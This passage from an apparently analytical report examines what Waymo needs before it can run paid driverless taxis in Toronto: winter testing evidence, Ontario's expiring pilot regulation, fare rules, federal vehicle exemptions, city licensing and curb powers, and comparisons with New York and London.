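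Supervised testing would provide better evidence, if Waymo begins it before spring. The most useful figure would be takeovers per 1,000 kilometres on snowy roads, with the reasons for them. Readers would also need to know how much of the driving in snow the specialists did themselves. If they switched the software off whenever snow began to stick, as May Mobility's staff did in the December storm, a winter without incidents would not show that the software can drive in snow.

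Waslander objected when Tesla let customers test hands-free features in downtown Toronto with winter approaching. He said the customers had little or no training and had to find the software's limits on their own, according to the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *Self-driving vehicles aren't yet ready for Toronto winters*. Waymo uses trained specialists, which answers part of his objection. But even a specialist has less time to correct a mistake on ice, because the car takes much longer to stop.

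The test cars will also drive far too little in snow for anyone to learn much about their safety there from the number of crashes, and the winter could be mild, as Denver's was.

The change of equipment also makes it harder to apply the Jaguars' results to the sixth generation. Slush that clogged a Jaguar's cameras in January might not clog the newer ones, because the sixth generation has heaters and a cleaning system. The newer cameras would still need their own test even if the Jaguar's stayed clear.

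Bauchwitz told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo should collect "four seasons of data in the Northeast" before it carries paying riders there. Waymo could easily meet that standard in Toronto, where it will have at least one full winter and part of a second before 2028. Its testing would be more convincing if, in the second winter, the test cars used the same sensors and software as the taxis and the specialists let the system drive in real snow.

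## 2027 to 2028: the permissions a paid driverless service needs

Ontario has approved Waymo's cars for Toronto only with a person in the driver's seat. To sell driverless rides in 2028, Waymo needs the province's permission to operate without that person, a legal basis for charging fares, and probably a city licence. Ontario also has to write new rules, because the regulation behind the pilot program ends on 13 October 2027. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that Waymo had not said which rules would govern its paid service after that date.

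| Permission | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving and supervised testing | Ontario | Approved in October |
| Driverless testing | Ontario | Needs a new application; Waymo has not announced one |
| Charging fares | Ontario | Doubtful under the current regulation, which ends before 2028 |
| Using a vehicle that does not meet federal safety standards | Transport Canada | Unclear whether Waymo needs an exemption |
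| Running a taxi or ride-hail business | City of Toronto | The by-law licenses companies and human drivers |

### Taking the driver out

Waymo has to complete the whole application again for driverless testing, and the new approval would replace its current one. Ontario also requires advance approval for driverless tests on provincial highways, such as the 401.

An approval issued on 1 July 2027 would presumably last only 15 weeks, since it depends on the program's regulation, which ends in October. Waymo could apply sooner, but it would then be declaring its technology safe after a single Toronto winter, perhaps one in which people did most of the driving.

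California divides these steps more finely, requiring one permit to test without a driver, another to carry passengers during those tests, and a third to charge fares, as Forster (2026) explains in *A future of driverless rides draws closer*. The passenger permit requires a passenger safety plan. Ontario's published conditions for driverless testing don't mention passengers, although the Registrar could demand a similar plan from Waymo.

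### Whether Waymo could charge a fare

The current text of the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 306/15* (2015) does not mention fares. It allows an approved company's vehicle on the road if the vehicle is "being driven only for testing purposes", a condition that makes an ordinary taxi service hard to justify.

Waymo could argue that paying customers are part of the test, because it can't learn how people book, board and get out by running empty cars. Past practice gives this some support, since Gatik delivered groceries for Loblaw for years before the truck program existed, and Loblaw presumably paid. But those trucks served a single customer. A robotaxi that anyone could hail all day would be more a business than a test, and the word "only" weakens Waymo's argument.

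The Ontario Ministry of Transportation has said the program is for "non-commercial motor vehicles". That also doesn't settle whether paid rides are allowed, because in Ontario traffic law a commercial motor vehicle is broadly a truck or a bus, whether or not anyone pays for the trip.

The Government of Ontario's *Highway Traffic Act* (1990) sets a fine of $250 to $2,500 for breaking the regulation. Ten robotaxis could probably take in more than that in a day, so losing the approval would be the more serious penalty.

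### Why Ontario cannot simply extend the program again

The Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 268/25* (2025) has already extended the program once. Ontario can't extend it again under the present law, because the Highway Traffic Act requires every pilot regulation to end by the twelfth anniversary of its filing. Baker's *Appendix 2*, a reprint of the original regulation, gives the filing date as 13 October 2015, so the 2027 date is the latest the Act allows. The legislature passed an amendment in 2024 that would repeal several parts of the same section but leave the time limit unchanged.

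The ban on unapproved self-driving vehicles is in the same regulation, so it would end on the same day. That wouldn't give Waymo a sound basis for a taxi service, because the special rules on insurance and compensation would end too, and much of the remaining law assumes that a licensed person is driving. Ontario is unlikely to leave such a gap on purpose.

The simplest solution is a new pilot regulation, which would have its own filing date and could run for up to 12 more years. Ontario did something similar for trucks with *Ontario Regulation 161/25* (2025), which lasts until 2035. Cabinet can make such a regulation without a vote in the legislature, and could expressly allow fares. But a pilot project must be for research, testing or evaluation, so the government would have to justify paid rides as something it was evaluating.

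The legislature could instead lift the 12-year limit or pass a permanent law for driverless services. Either change would suit a permanent business better, and Premier Doug Ford's party has the majority to pass it. Legislation would also force a public debate, which a cabinet regulation would not.

Ontario has just over ten months left, and it has been slow with this program before. Its Ministry of Transportation proposed changes in September 2021 and took almost four years to decide against them.

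The ministry must also decide how safe a robotaxi has to be before it allows paid rides. Jerome Brideau, a ministry official, asked in a 2025 presentation whether people expected automated vehicles to be as safe as human drivers, significantly safer or nearly perfect. If Waymo's American record carried over to Toronto, its cars would probably be significantly safer than human drivers as measured by injury crashes, but not nearly perfect.

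### Whether the vehicle needs a federal exemption

In Canada, the federal government sets safety standards for new and imported vehicles, and the provinces regulate driving. To test a vehicle that does not meet the federal standards, a company needs an exemption from Transport Canada, the federal transport department.

It isn't clear whether Waymo needs one. The Jaguars probably don't, because Jaguar sold the I-Pace in Canada and Waymo's version keeps the steering wheel and pedals. But cars built for the American market can differ in small ways, and Ontario's regulation bars Waymo from adding equipment that makes a car break the federal rules.

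There is more doubt about the Ojai, the van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo's sixth-generation system. To use it in Toronto, Waymo needs either the manufacturer's certification that it meets Canadian standards or an exemption. An exemption would cover the vehicle's construction, such as its lights and crash protection, and would not be evidence that the software drives well.

### What the city can control

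Toronto has very little power over the tests. During the Magna trial, city staff wrote that the city had "no regulatory authority over this pilot".

A paid service would give the city more influence, because Toronto licenses the business of carrying passengers. Its by-law covers taxis, limousines and ride-hail services (City of Toronto, 2024) and requires licences for both drivers and the companies that arrange the rides.

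The city could treat Waymo as a ride-hail company, but a robotaxi has no driver to license, so the city would have to decide which of a driver's duties the company should take over. For example, a human driver can check on a passenger who falls asleep or becomes ill. The city might require Waymo to monitor the cabin and answer calls within a set time, although more monitoring would mean less privacy.

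Toronto has already struggled to limit the number of ride-hail drivers. The City of Toronto records that council capped vehicle-for-hire licences in October 2023. Council lifted the cap that December, after Uber challenged it in court. A year later, staff proposed a new cap at the 80,429 ride-hail licences the city had already issued, according to blogTO's *Rideshare driver speaks out against Toronto's new cap on Uber and Lyft* (2024). The outcome of that proposal is unclear.

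The 2024 proposal would have done little to restrain Waymo, because it exempted zero-emission vehicles and all of Waymo's cars are electric. Limiting robotaxis downtown would require a separate rule. McGrath suggests capping their number in the most congested area at the busiest times, though he acknowledges that demand for rides is also highest then.

He also suggests using the city's power over ride-hailing to charge driverless cars for the congestion they cause. A charge on each empty kilometre would give Waymo a reason to drive less without passengers. At the California average of 4.5 empty kilometres per trip, a hypothetical charge of 25 cents per empty kilometre would cost Waymo about $1.13 a trip, and cutting the empty distance to three kilometres would reduce that to 75 cents. A flat fee of $1.13 per trip would raise the same amount at first but would not reward Waymo for reducing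 the empty distance.

To charge by distance, the city would need detailed mileage records, which it could demand as a condition of the licence. But a court might treat a charge that mainly raised money as a tax, and Ontario restricts the taxes a city can impose.

Control over the curb may be the city's most useful power. The city already decides where vehicles may stop on most streets, and it can ticket a driverless car because parking tickets go to the vehicle's owner. The imagined fleet of 500 robotaxis would make about 18,000 pickups and drop-offs a day. Most would cause no trouble, but a few hundred outside Union Station at rush hour could block a bike lane or a streetcar. The city could mark nearby stopping places and require Waymo to add them to its maps.

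Some planning for this may have started. In July 2026, Councillor Dianne Saxe (2026) proposed that staff develop a curb strategy covering autonomous vehicles and vehicles for hire, with a progress report in 2027. Saxe warned that self-driving vehicles could increase competition for curb space, but accepted that they could also be safer and cheaper. It is unclear whether council adopted the motion.

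### How the province can override the city

Any of these measures could fail if the province objected. In 2024, Ontario passed a law to remove bike lanes from three major Toronto streets. Cyclists challenged it and won at first, but McGrath writes that the government later persuaded the Court of Appeal that the legislature had the power to remove the lanes. In November 2025, the province banned the automated speed cameras that Toronto and other cities were using.

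Earlier provincial governments have also blocked the city. Council voted in 2016 to put tolls on the Gardiner Expressway and the Don Valley Parkway, but then-premier Kathleen Wynne refused to allow them.

A new pilot regulation would not automatically cancel Toronto's power to license taxis. The Highway Traffic Act lists the laws that a pilot regulation overrides, and the City of Toronto Act, which gives the city that power, isn't among them. But a by-law generally has no effect where it conflicts with a provincial regulation. If Ontario expressly allowed paid robotaxis in Toronto, the city probably couldn't use its licensing by-law to ban them. It would have a better chance of defending rules on stopping, data or passenger safety, unless the province specifically prohibited those.

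### The mayor and council elected in October

Olivia Chow defeated Councillor Brad Bradford on 26 October 2026 to win a second term as mayor (Talbot, 2026, *Olivia Chow batters Bradford on way to second term as Toronto mayor*). Fox (2026), in *Olivia Chow gets second term as Toronto mayor*, called the victory decisive and described a campaign focused on affordability. Voters cast 989,990 ballots (City of Toronto, 2026, *Toronto City Clerk certifies 2026 Toronto municipal election results*).

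The new council does not appear to have taken a position on Waymo by early December, weeks into its term. The best guide to Chow's view is still her statement before the election that she would not support the company if it eliminated jobs or drove down wages. An affordability mandate doesn't clearly give council a reason to support or oppose Waymo, because cheaper robotaxi rides would help some passengers but reduce the income of drivers who are also struggling with the cost of living.

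### Whether to restrict robotaxis early

McGrath thinks the city should start work on its rules as soon as possible. He argues that technology companies often begin small and grow until they can rally their customers against regulation. His examples are Uber and, more recently, TikTok, which faced action by American legislators. If Toronto waits until thousands of people depend on Waymo, councillors may find a cap much harder to pass.

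The comparison with Uber is only partly right. Uber started operating in Toronto without the city's permission and fought over the rules afterwards, whereas Waymo cannot run any driverless cars without the province's approval. Governments therefore have more control over Waymo at the start than they had over Uber. But most of that control belongs to Ontario, so McGrath's warning applies well to the city, which has less power and could easily lose it.

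The main argument against a cap is that it might keep safer drivers off the road. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the San Francisco power cut, told Forster he was concerned about automated driving but "terrified about human driving".

The effect of a fleet cap on injury crashes depends heavily on how passengers would travel instead. If the city limited the imagined fleet of 500 robotaxis to 250, the 250 excluded cars would have driven about 16.8 million kilometres a year and, at Waymo's American rate, had about seven injury crashes. If all their passengers took human-driven ride-hail trips instead, those drivers would have about 37 injury crashes at the American human rate. By this rough calculation, the cap would lead to roughly 30 more injury crashes a year, most of them minor.

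The cap would lead to about 16 more crashes with the invented mix of trips used earlier, in which some passengers would otherwise drive themselves or go without a car. If human drivers in Toronto crashed half as often as Waymo's benchmark assumes, the two figures would fall to about 11 and 4. If every passenger would otherwise have taken transit, walked or cycled, the cap would prevent about seven crashes, not counting any injuries on those other trips.

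So a broad cap could do more harm than good, particularly if most of Waymo's customers came from Uber and taxis. McGrath's narrower cap, which would apply to the most crowded streets at the worst times, would put fewer of these safety benefits at risk, and many downtown passengers have a subway or streetcar nearby. Any number set now would still be a guess, because Waymo hasn't announced a fleet size or service area. The city could write the data and curb rules first and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to impose a cap.

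### New York and London

In New York, the state legislature has been the main obstacle. State law effectively requires a person at the wheel. In August 2025, New York City allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars with specialists in the driver's seat, but the city could not authorize a driverless taxi service by itself. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked legislators' support.

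New York legislators could stop the plan because it needed their votes. Ontario's cabinet can make a new pilot regulation on its own, so opponents in Toronto would have fewer chances to block one. Drivers and transit supporters would have to persuade Ford and his ministers directly.

The sequence of permissions is clearer in London. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national government decides whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, licenses the company that operates it with nobody in charge on board, and issues permits for passenger services. Most of the system is due to take effect in the second half of 2027, but the government opened passenger permits early so that pilots could start in 2026. Forster reported in October 2026 that Waymo was still preparing to launch in London.

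The British law also addresses a version of Brideau's question by requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

The UK's national government needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, before it can issue a passenger permit for a taxi-like service in London. Toronto has no such guarantee, but Ontario could include one in the rules it has to write before October 2027. Chow's new council has until then to ask for it.
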